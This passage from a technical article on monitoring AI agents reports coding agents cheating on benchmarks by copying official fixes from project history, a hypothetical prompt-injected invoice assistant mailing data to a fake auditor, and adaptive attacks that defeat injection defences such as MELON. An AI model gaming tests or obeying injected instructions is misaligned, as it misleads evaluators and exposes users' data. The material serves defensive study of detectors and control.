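The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed and the share is still 2%. Say the department accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm if that is true, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the share has risen to 5%. (This second probability is the test's power.) The normal approximation, which treats the observed share as following a bell curve, gives the number of runs:

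$$n = \left(\frac{2.326\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}{0.05-0.02}\right)^2 \approx 288.$$

On a bell curve, 99% of outcomes fall below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and 80% fall below the point 0.842 standard deviations above it. The first term therefore sets the alarm line far enough above 2%, and the second keeps it far enough below 5%.

In 290 runs, the department would expect 5.8 with outside mail at the old share and 14.5 at the new one, and the alarm line is at 12. The approximation is slightly optimistic with counts this small. An exact binomial calculation gives a false-alarm chance of 1.5% and a power of 79% for an alarm at 12, or 0.6% and 69% for an alarm at 13. The formula also assumes the department knows the old share exactly. If the department has to estimate both shares from equal numbers of runs, it needs about 750 from each period.

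This method can't find one harmful run. A single theft adds one to a count with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and the alarm threshold is six above the expected value. More data makes a single theft harder to detect, because over 2,900 runs the standard deviation is about 7.5 and the theft still adds only one. Even after a correct alarm, someone has to read 14 or 15 outside e-mails, about six of which the department would have expected anyway. The method is useful for problems that affect many runs, such as a changed model or a poisoned document that the assistant keeps retrieving.

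### Comparing whole distributions

The share of outside e-mails is a single number chosen in advance. A two-sample test can compare whole outputs instead. Its null hypothesis is that two sets of outputs, such as last month's and this month's, come from the same distribution. The tester calculates a test statistic that measures how different the two sets are, then needs to know how large it would be by chance.

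A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If nothing has changed, the labels "last month" and "this month" are arbitrary, so the tester pools the outputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the original. If that happens in 4 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.004, low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level. The test needs no formula for the distribution of the text, but it assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs prompted by the same e-mail thread are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated runs.

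For text, a common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two outputs. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent outputs from the old distribution $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ from the new distribution $Q$, then

$$\text{MMD}_k(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The formula compares similarity within each group with similarity between groups. (Many textbooks call this quantity the squared MMD.) A simple kernel for text counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token, after padding the shorter one:

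$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

The MMD works on tool sequences too. Padded to five steps, run A matches itself at all five positions and run B at none, because B begins with a different tool and its later steps don't line up with A's. If every old run was like A and the new runs are half A and half B, the MMD is $5 + 2.5 - 2 \times 2.5 = 2.5$. If the new runs are half A and half C, the MMD is zero, because this kernel doesn't compare recipients.

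### From Model Equality Testing to cheaper probes

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this test to hosted models. They asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and compared their completions with those of a trusted copy. With ten completions per prompt and the position-matching kernel, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level for detecting models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save money). Kernels that counted only identical completions did worse, because small samples of long text rarely contain duplicates.

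In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Most later methods are designed to make such tests cheap enough to run continuously. The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and requests a one-token reply with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A permutation test then compares their averages from two periods. This method detected small model changes better than Model Equality Testing. It is very cheap, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs.

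Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, even after a small change to the model. A border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these inputs, they sent random short prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in a provider's changelog about replacing a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

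*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings of replies to a fixed set of prompts. The system detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that ask for simple choices among letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the frequencies form a fingerprint.

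| Method | Replies per check | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 of up to 50 tokens | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probabilities | 10 of one token from each period | AUROC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | 15 of one token | AUROC 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Embedding fingerprints | 800 of a few tokens | Five of five types of change found, one late | Not reported |
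| Choice frequencies | 250 short answers | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the log-probability and border-input tests had to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, while the last method had to detect that one model had been replaced with another, which is much easier.

A provider may also replace the model for only some requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred queries to detect substitution that affected 10% of requests, and their test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints. Their method scores the replies on a local machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also requires an authentic local copy of the model, so it works only for models with published weights.

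### Checking again and again

A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm is safe to run once. If the department runs it every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41%, even if nothing changes. Sequential methods account for repeated checking.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. For the invoice assistant, with $x_t$ recording whether run $t$ mailed an outside address, the update rule is

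$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of that outcome at the old 2% share and $p_1$ at the suspected 5%. A run with an outside e-mail adds $\ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92$, and any other run subtracts 0.03. It takes about 30 quiet runs to cancel one outside e-mail. At the old share these e-mails are 50 runs apart on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At the new share they are 20 apart, and it climbs. After an alarm, the last time the sum was at zero is an estimate of when the change began, a rule that *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses to find where an attack begins within a prompt.

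With a threshold of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, CUSUM is guaranteed to run for an average of at least 1,000 runs before a false alarm, provided that the runs are independent and the old share really is 2%. This guarantee can be very conservative. By a standard approximation, the actual average here is over 100,000 runs, and the monitor takes about 400 runs to detect the rise to 5%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would give a false alarm roughly every 2,000 runs and cut the detection delay to about 150. An operator with a good baseline should therefore simulate the monitor before choosing a threshold.

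An e-value offers a different guarantee. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and one can think of it as the return on a fair bet against that hypothesis. The department starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$ after each run with an outside e-mail, and by $0.95/0.98 \approx 0.97$ after any other run. At the old share the expected multiplier is

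$$0.02 \times 2.5 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.95}{0.98} = 1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the department looks and whenever it stops. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of an outside e-mail, given everything so far, never exceeds 2%.

However, the stake shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 500 normal runs it is typically around 0.002, and a new problem has to make up that loss before it can trigger an alarm. CUSUM avoids this by restarting at zero whenever it would fall below zero. It is the logarithm of the same product, counted from whichever starting point gives the strongest evidence. But CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, whereas the single bet has a 99% chance of never giving one. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extended the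 restarting approach to data that don't follow a known family of distributions and proved a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm.

Both monitors depend on a guess about the change. If the share of outside mail rises only to 3%, the stake in a bet designed for 5% still tends to shrink over time, and the alarm may never come. Spreading the stake over many possible rates helps. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested such a mixture on agents facing an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, and none of the 48 control runs raised an alarm. The result is encouraging, but some violations still got through, and the monitor needs a reliable way to recognise each one.

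In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor learn what to bet on as text arrives. They replace the known baseline with a sample of normal cases, and their false-alarm guarantee holds only as that sample grows large. In their experiments, 30 cases were enough. I would not rely on 30 for the invoice assistant, because more than half of samples that size would contain no outside e-mail, and every legitimate outside e-mail would then look like evidence of a change.

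Settings can also fail to transfer between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. The planned drift was the only change in those tests. When conversation history built up normally, a decline began at the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline.

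### Changed requests or changed software?

An alarm on live runs may have nothing to do with the software. The share of runs that mail outside is

$$P(\text{outside}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,P(\text{outside} \mid x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of requests of type $x$, which depends on the users, and the second factor depends on the assistant and the data it reads. Suppose the assistant mails outside in 1% of ordinary invoice runs and 21% of supplier queries. If supplier queries make up 5% of requests, the overall share is 2%. If they rise to 20% at the end of the financial year, it is 5%, exactly the change in the example, with the same software as before.

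Zhou and colleagues faced this ambiguity at a hospital where AI "scribes" draft clinical notes and doctors edit them. A shift in the drafts and edits could come from a new model or prompt, or from doctors who had started to trust the drafts too much. The researchers tested their monitors on a known model update, so they knew the cause in advance, which an operator usually doesn't.

Fixed probe prompts hold $\pi(x)$ constant. Every night, the department could rerun the test invoices it keeps for checking model updates and compare the results with those from earlier nights. If the probe results change, the software has changed. If only the live runs change, the cause is more likely to be in the requests or the data. Probes can detect changes unrelated to their subject matter. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia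 articles.

Probes can be too sensitive. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or system prompt, and even minor changes made some models fail the audit. A tolerance for small differences helps. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score two models' replies to the same prompts for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, and use e-values to test whether the difference exceeds a limit that the operator sets. With no tolerance, their test detected almost 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

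Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. Probes without the trigger will get normal-looking responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can recognise probes and send them to the genuine model. A repeated request to pick a colour is easy to recognise. Short probes sent directly to the provider also bypass the assistant's system prompt, tools and documents, so they don't test those parts.

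Probes also miss run C, because the injected sentence was in a real e-mail and the test invoices don't contain it. The department could plant an injection among the probes to learn whether a new model version is easier to fool, but that wouldn't reveal an attack in the actual mailbox. If injected e-mails caused the rise from 2% to 5%, the probe results would stay steady and the department might blame its users.

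Separating live runs by type of request can help explain a rise in outside e-mail. If supplier queries have become more common but each type of request still leads to outside e-mail as often as before, the change in requests explains the rise. If the mix is the same and ordinary invoices now lead to outside e-mail in 4% of runs instead of 1%, someone should read those e-mails. Separating the runs makes the samples smaller, because at the usual mix only about 15 of 290 runs are supplier queries.

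## What to compare with when past behaviour is no guide

Every monitor described so far needs a record of behaviour that the operator trusts. The accounts department has no such record on the day it installs the invoice assistant, and a later change to the model or the tools may make the record it has built unusable. It can still compare a run with other references, such as what similar agents do, what the same agent does with altered input, what the task calls for, or what normally happens inside the model.

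### Comparing agents with one another

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and shows a human reviewer what one group does unusually often. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. Nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance.

That matters because a judge can miss a problem that hasn't been described to it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the project's history. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model labelled it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they supplied a report describing the exploit.

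Hodoscope works in four steps:

1. It splits every run into single tool calls.
2. A language model summarises each call in two lines, one for the action and one for its apparent purpose. The summary leaves out names of files and libraries, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
3. It converts the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar summaries close together.
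4. It estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.

For group $g$ out of $K$ groups, the difference at point $p$ is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the estimated density of that group's actions. Regions with a positive difference appear in red, and the reviewer clicks on points there to read the original calls. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It repeatedly picks the action with the highest product of a weight, which rises with $\Delta_g$, and the distance to the nearest action already picked. The distance saves the reviewer from reading twenty copies of the same thing.

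The tool revealed an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to rewrite it. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands for browsing project history. The original code was still in that history, and the agent had been copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. (All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so 12.5 points is probably two tasks, and chance may explain part of those smaller drops.)

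Zhong and colleagues measured the reduction in review work by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. Their tests included ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
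| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a version that simply favoured the densest regions of the map did almost as well. These figures are also based on the assumption that the reviewer recognises cheating on sight.

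If every group has the same fault to the same degree, the densities cancel and nothing turns red. The Commit0 flaw inflated five models' scores, but it still stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it so often. Suppose the purchasing department runs a copy of the invoice assistant. If only the accounts mailbox receives injected e-mails, messages to "auditors" might form a cluster there, but if both mailboxes receive them, the comparison shows no difference. A single theft forms no cluster in either case, and the summaries might omit the recipient unless someone changes the summarising instructions to keep it.

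Differences can also be harmless, because accounts and purchasing do different work. Hodoscope leaves the reviewer to decide whether a difference is a problem. Describing a real problem to an automated judge can then improve or worsen its detection. Adding six examples from Hodoscope to the judge's instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on ImpossibleBench from 0.619 to 0.684, but with GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%.

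### Running the agent again with something changed

An agent's run can be compared with a second run that leaves out the user's request, which is how *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection. The agent's next tool call ordinarily depends on what the user asked for. If an injected instruction has taken over, the agent will probably make the same call with or without the request.

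At each step, MELON gives the model all the tool responses so far, but replaces the request with a neutral one, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It stores any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run. It then converts each call $c$ from the real run, and each stored call $h$, into a short description and an embedding $\phi$. MELON stops the agent if, for any pair,

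$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8.$$

MELON needs the store because the masked run has no user task to finish first, so it may reach the injected task several steps before the real run. For e-mails, MELON compares only the recipients.

In invoice run C, the masked run would contain Halden's e-mail and the supplier record. The model would probably follow the injected sentence and propose an e-mail to the "auditor". The real run proposes the same e-mail, so MELON would raise an alarm. Run A has no injected instruction, so its masked run should produce only a summary. MELON could therefore catch run C on the assistant's first day, while a baseline of tool order can't catch it even with a year of past runs.

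Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 attacks from AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 16.1% to 0.24%, averaged over four styles of injection. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%, and the second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

MELON flagged 9 of the 97 benign tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks and that flagging them was not an error. The requests are risky, but a user who wants the to-do list done will still regard the alarm as false.

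Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attack was carried out in the text of the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the real run reused information it already had while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match.

The proof behind the word "provable" in MELON's subtitle applies to an extended version with $n$ different neutral requests. It bounds the chance of a false alarm by $e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$, where $\theta$ is the threshold and $\mu$ is the average similarity score in benign runs. With $\theta = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.3$ and 100 requests, the bound is about 0.0003, but this would take 100 extra model calls at every step. The bound also assumes that the requests fail independently, and an injection that gets past one may well get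 past the others.

#### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who knows about MELON can defeat it fairly easily. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it against an automated attacker that had a description of the defence, feedback from it and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, none of the standard attacks had succeeded against MELON in these cases, but the automated attacker succeeded in 82% of them, and in 90% when allowed 500 attempts. An attacker could, for example, write an injection that applies only if the user has asked about an invoice, so that the masked run ignores it.

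AttriGuard keeps the user's request and changes the tool responses instead. A language model rewrites them to contain the same facts but fewer commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text contains an instruction to send one. AttriGuard then runs the agent again on the rewritten responses, keeping its earlier actions fixed so that the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. If the proposed tool call no longer appears, AttriGuard blocks it. The test allows for some random variation. When the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

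In the AttriGuard experiments, no standard attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. The average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini. Ordinary variation still caused false alarms in long runs. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard cut Llama's completion of benign tasks by roughly 20%.

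*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different system from the Agent-Sentry covered in the discussion of baselines, combines both kinds of change. It can compare four versions of each step, pairing the real or masked request with the original or cleaned data. It also follows the results over three steps to catch an attack that takes over gradually. When it finds an injected instruction, it removes the instruction and lets the agent continue.

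They tested all three defences on 949 attacks and 97 benign tasks. The ranges below cover three models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2–38.9% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0–1.9% | 14.4–23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 20.6–25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2.1–5.2% |

MELON and AttriGuard both did worse here than in their designers' own tests, although the models and attacks differed. AgentSentry's figures also come from its designers, and its results were worse in harder tests. When the injected material had to persist through longer runs, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and AgentSentry interrupted 9 of 96 benign runs. Benign tasks also took an average of 38 seconds instead of 17.

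*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports an even worse result for MELON. Newly generated attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% of the time with no defence. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the difference may be a single attack, but the results show no sign of protection. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to remove injected instructions from incoming data, cut the rate to 7.5%.

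Reruns work less well when the data is supposed to determine the action. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send payment details to the contact named on the invoice, and a forged invoice names the attacker. Removing commands from the invoice changes nothing, because the false contact is written as a plain fact. In AgentSentry's adaptive tests, two of 19 working attacks succeeded, and both used such a false recipient. A study by He and colleagues excluded the most extreme case, in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action. A rerun can show that the data caused the action, but someone still has to decide whether the user wanted that and whether the data is true.

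### Checking a run against its purpose

An operator can also work out which actions a task permits and flag everything else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) divides recent work on such controls into four groups: specifying a policy, tracking who has delegated authority to whom, checking individual actions, and controlling where data flows. These checks can work without a long record of past behaviour, but someone or something has to specify what is permitted.

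*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generates much of the policy automatically from a supervised trial. In its experiments, 60 benign runs of each application were enough to write a policy. These runs are still a record of past behaviour, but a short one, and a person can read and correct the resulting rules.

AgentGuardian first builds a graph of the tool orders that occurred in the trial. For each tool, it then converts the inputs into embeddings, groups similar ones, and has a language model write text patterns that cover each group. A pattern might accept any e-mail address at the company's own domain, for example. Finally, it records limits on features such as input length, processing time and time of day. It allows a call to a tool only if

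$$\text{the order is in the graph} \;\wedge\; (R_1 \vee R_2 \vee \dots \vee R_K),$$

where rule $R_k$ holds if the input matches the patterns and limits for group $k$. If the trial of the invoice assistant contained only e-mails to colleagues, this policy would probably block run C.

AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 policy violations in tests on a research assistant and an IT support agent, and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 benign runs. With only 20 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 1% to 32%. Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half followed legitimate workflows that the trial hadn't included. AgentGuardian also flagged six benign requests in which the agent made mistakes without an attacker, such as inventing file names, but Abaev and colleagues count those separately.

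The rules can be looser than they look. In one published policy, the pattern for a file-reading tool is supposed to limit the agent to text files in two folders, but its last alternative accepts any path that ends in `.txt` and contains no spaces. With only 10 trial runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text. An administrator who reads the rules before switching them on can fix such mistakes, which is harder with a statistical baseline.

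#### Planned and unplanned steps

A plan covers one task, so it can be much narrower than a policy, which covers everything an agent may ever do. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that records the tools an agent plans to use and compares them with the tools it calls. If $P$ is the set of planned tools and $E$ the set of executed ones, the platform reports the tools in both sets, the unplanned tools $E \setminus P$ and the missing tools $P \setminus E$. It also builds a list of trusted web hosts from the plan and from approved visits. If the agent contacts an unlisted host whose name is within two character edits of a trusted one, such as `examp1e.com` for `example.com`, the platform labels it a likely impostor.

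Toruk doesn't report how accurately the comparison detects attacks. The comparison would miss run C, because a plan to process an invoice includes all four tools and run C uses exactly those four. The plan would also have to name the recipient for the comparison to catch run C. The platform's stop command also depends on the agent's cooperation, so an agent that can't reach the control channel keeps running.

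If the invoice assistant reads the e-mail before making its plan, the injected request can become part of the plan, and the theft will then match it. CaMeL, another defence that He and colleagues tested, avoids this by planning before the agent sees any outside data. None of their standard attacks succeeded against it. But with Gemini, the defended agent completed 38.0% of benign tasks, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent, because it can't adapt a plan made in advance to what it finds.

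Many legitimate tasks need a step that nobody planned. Halden's invoice might refer to a credit note from a sister company, so the assistant would have to look up a second supplier. Some defences block any such step. Tool Filter, for example, has the model choose the necessary tools based on the user's request, then prohibits the rest. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it interrupted 17.5% of benign tasks with GPT-4o and 95.9% with Qwen3-Max, which completed only 6.2% of its tasks.

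IPIGuard is more permissive. It plans a graph of tool calls but lets the agent add calls to read-only tools. Two studies reported conflicting results on benign tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, IPIGuard raised Gemini's completion rate from 57.6% to 73.9%, partly because the planned order stopped the model from pausing to ask the user for the current time. Zhang and colleagues tested other models and found that IPIGuard interrupted 37% to 44% of benign tasks. Some attacks got through in both studies.

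Unplanned reading can also be harmful. Half of the attacks in AgentSentry's tests of longer runs kept the authorised recipient but made the agent collect extra data for the message. The agent then used a planned tool to e-mail the right person, but the message contained data that person shouldn't have received. Of these 48 attacks, 43 succeeded without the comparison over several steps and 7 succeeded with it.

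A reasonable compromise for the invoice assistant would be to allow unplanned lookups of suppliers connected with the invoice, but require an employee to approve any unplanned e-mail or new recipient. The credit note would then cause no delay, while the e-mail to the "auditor" would wait for approval. This works only if approval requests are rare enough for the employee to read them properly.

### Looking inside the model

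The methods above all examine the agent's inputs and actions. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead uses the model's internal activity to check whether an output arose for the usual reasons. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, introduced the idea in 2022. The method could suit software with varied behaviour, because a familiar process may still produce a new sentence.

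ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't output.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In its trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector would miss the change if it compared only the pictures, but would raise an alarm if it could compare the reasons.

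The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed finding an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted examples, then testing whether it also accounts for a new output. ARC acknowledged that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that finding explanations for large models might prove impossible. Experiments have mostly used a simpler substitute, checking whether the model's internal activity looks statistically unusual.

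*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) measures this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers derived from the model's activations (the values its internal units take while processing an input), $\mu$ is the average list for trusted examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how those numbers normally vary together. A deviation of a given size adds more distance where trusted examples vary less. If two of the numbers are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds as much distance as a deviation of 50 in the second.

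In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this and many other scores on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when another set did. The trusted examples contained only easy questions with names from the correct set. The detector had to tell correct reasoning from the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

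Earlier versions of the test used "Alice" for every correct example and "Bob" for every faulty one, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice. Using 16 names for each kind of example made the test fairer, and detection became harder on most tasks.

Among detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples, the best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to chance. No detector worked on every model and task. An operator with a new model would therefore have to test a detector on known faults before relying on it, though unknown faults might behave differently from the known ones.

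Methods closer to ARC's original idea haven't clearly done better. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of the mechanistic techniques tested consistently outperformed baselines that used only activations. Scoring whole batches of examples worked better than scoring one at a time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which measure how much two examples depend on the same model parameters. If a new output has little such overlap with any trusted example, it may come from a different mechanism.

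Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, report higher figures for a related method they call hidden state forensics. Their detector looks for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), false statements and backdoors. It first finds the layers where activations differ most between normal and abnormal examples. It then measures how many neurons in those layers respond and how strongly, and a small classifier uses these measurements to label new inputs.

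Average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 91.9% to 92.0% for backdoors and 82.7% for false statements. But the classifier learns from labelled abnormal examples as well as normal ones. That makes it closer to TrajAD, which learned from inserted faults, than to a detector trained only on normal examples. Johnston and colleagues gave their detectors no labelled faults, so the two sets of results can't show that hidden state forensics is the better method.

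The accounts department probably couldn't use either method, because it rents its model from a provider and can't see the activations. The provider could, and so could the department if it ran an open model itself. Even then, it isn't clear that the activations in run C would look abnormal. The model follows instructions in every run, and the injected sentence may activate much the same parts of the model as the employee's request. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested instructions hidden in an agent's data.

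The table lists what each method needs before it can judge a run, and how it would probably treat run C.

| Method | What it must have in advance | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | At least two comparable groups of runs, and a reviewer who can recognise a fault | Unlikely to stand out as a single theft |
| MELON | A neutral request to replace the user's | Alarm, unless the attacker has planned for MELON |
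| AttriGuard and AgentSentry | A division of inputs into trusted and untrusted | Alarm |
| AgentGuardian | A supervised trial without attacks, 60 runs per application in the experiments | Alarm if the trial had no outside e-mail |
| BekchiAI's plan comparison | A list of intended tools, made before the agent reads outside data | No alarm, because all four tools were planned |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Access to activations, and trusted examples | Unknown |
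| Hidden state forensics | Access to activations, and labelled normal and abnormal examples | Unknown |

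## Host intrusion detection applied to AI agents

The accounts department can record what the invoice assistant does on its own machine, even though it can't see inside the rented model. Host intrusion detection looks for attacks in such records, which cover system calls, file changes and new processes. The methods are much older than language models, and many companies already use them. However, they were designed for mail servers and print programs, and an agent behaves quite differently.

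### A profile made of short sequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed that a program's short sequences of system calls form a stable profile of its normal behaviour. The full sequence of calls from one run of a complex program will probably be new, but the order of neighbouring calls hardly varies.

Suppose a small mail program makes these six calls in a normal run:

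`open, read, close, connect, write, close`

Sliding a window of three calls along the trace gives four sequences, which become the baseline:

- `open, read, close`
- `read, close, connect`
- `close, connect, write`
- `connect, write, close`

An attacker then takes over the program and makes it start another process, so the trace becomes `open, read, close, fork, connect, write, close`. Three of its five windows contain `fork` and match nothing in the baseline, so one extra call makes 60% of the windows abnormal. But the method ignores arguments, so if the program only sends its message to the wrong person, every window matches, and the e-mail in run C would go undetected.

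*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) introduced this version, which stores exact sequences. Researchers call it STIDE, for sequence time-delay embedding. The 1996 version instead recorded which calls followed which at each distance within the window.

The first experiments were on sendmail, a widely used mail server. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 varied test messages and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With windows of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons.

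Hofmeyr and colleagues measured false alarms in live use by recording 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A baseline built from 700 jobs gave about one false alarm per 100 jobs, and doubling the baseline roughly halved that rate. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a print job so large that the program ran out of disk space. The researchers had only one attack on the print program to test, so they couldn't measure how many others the detector would miss.

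### An agent can start any program

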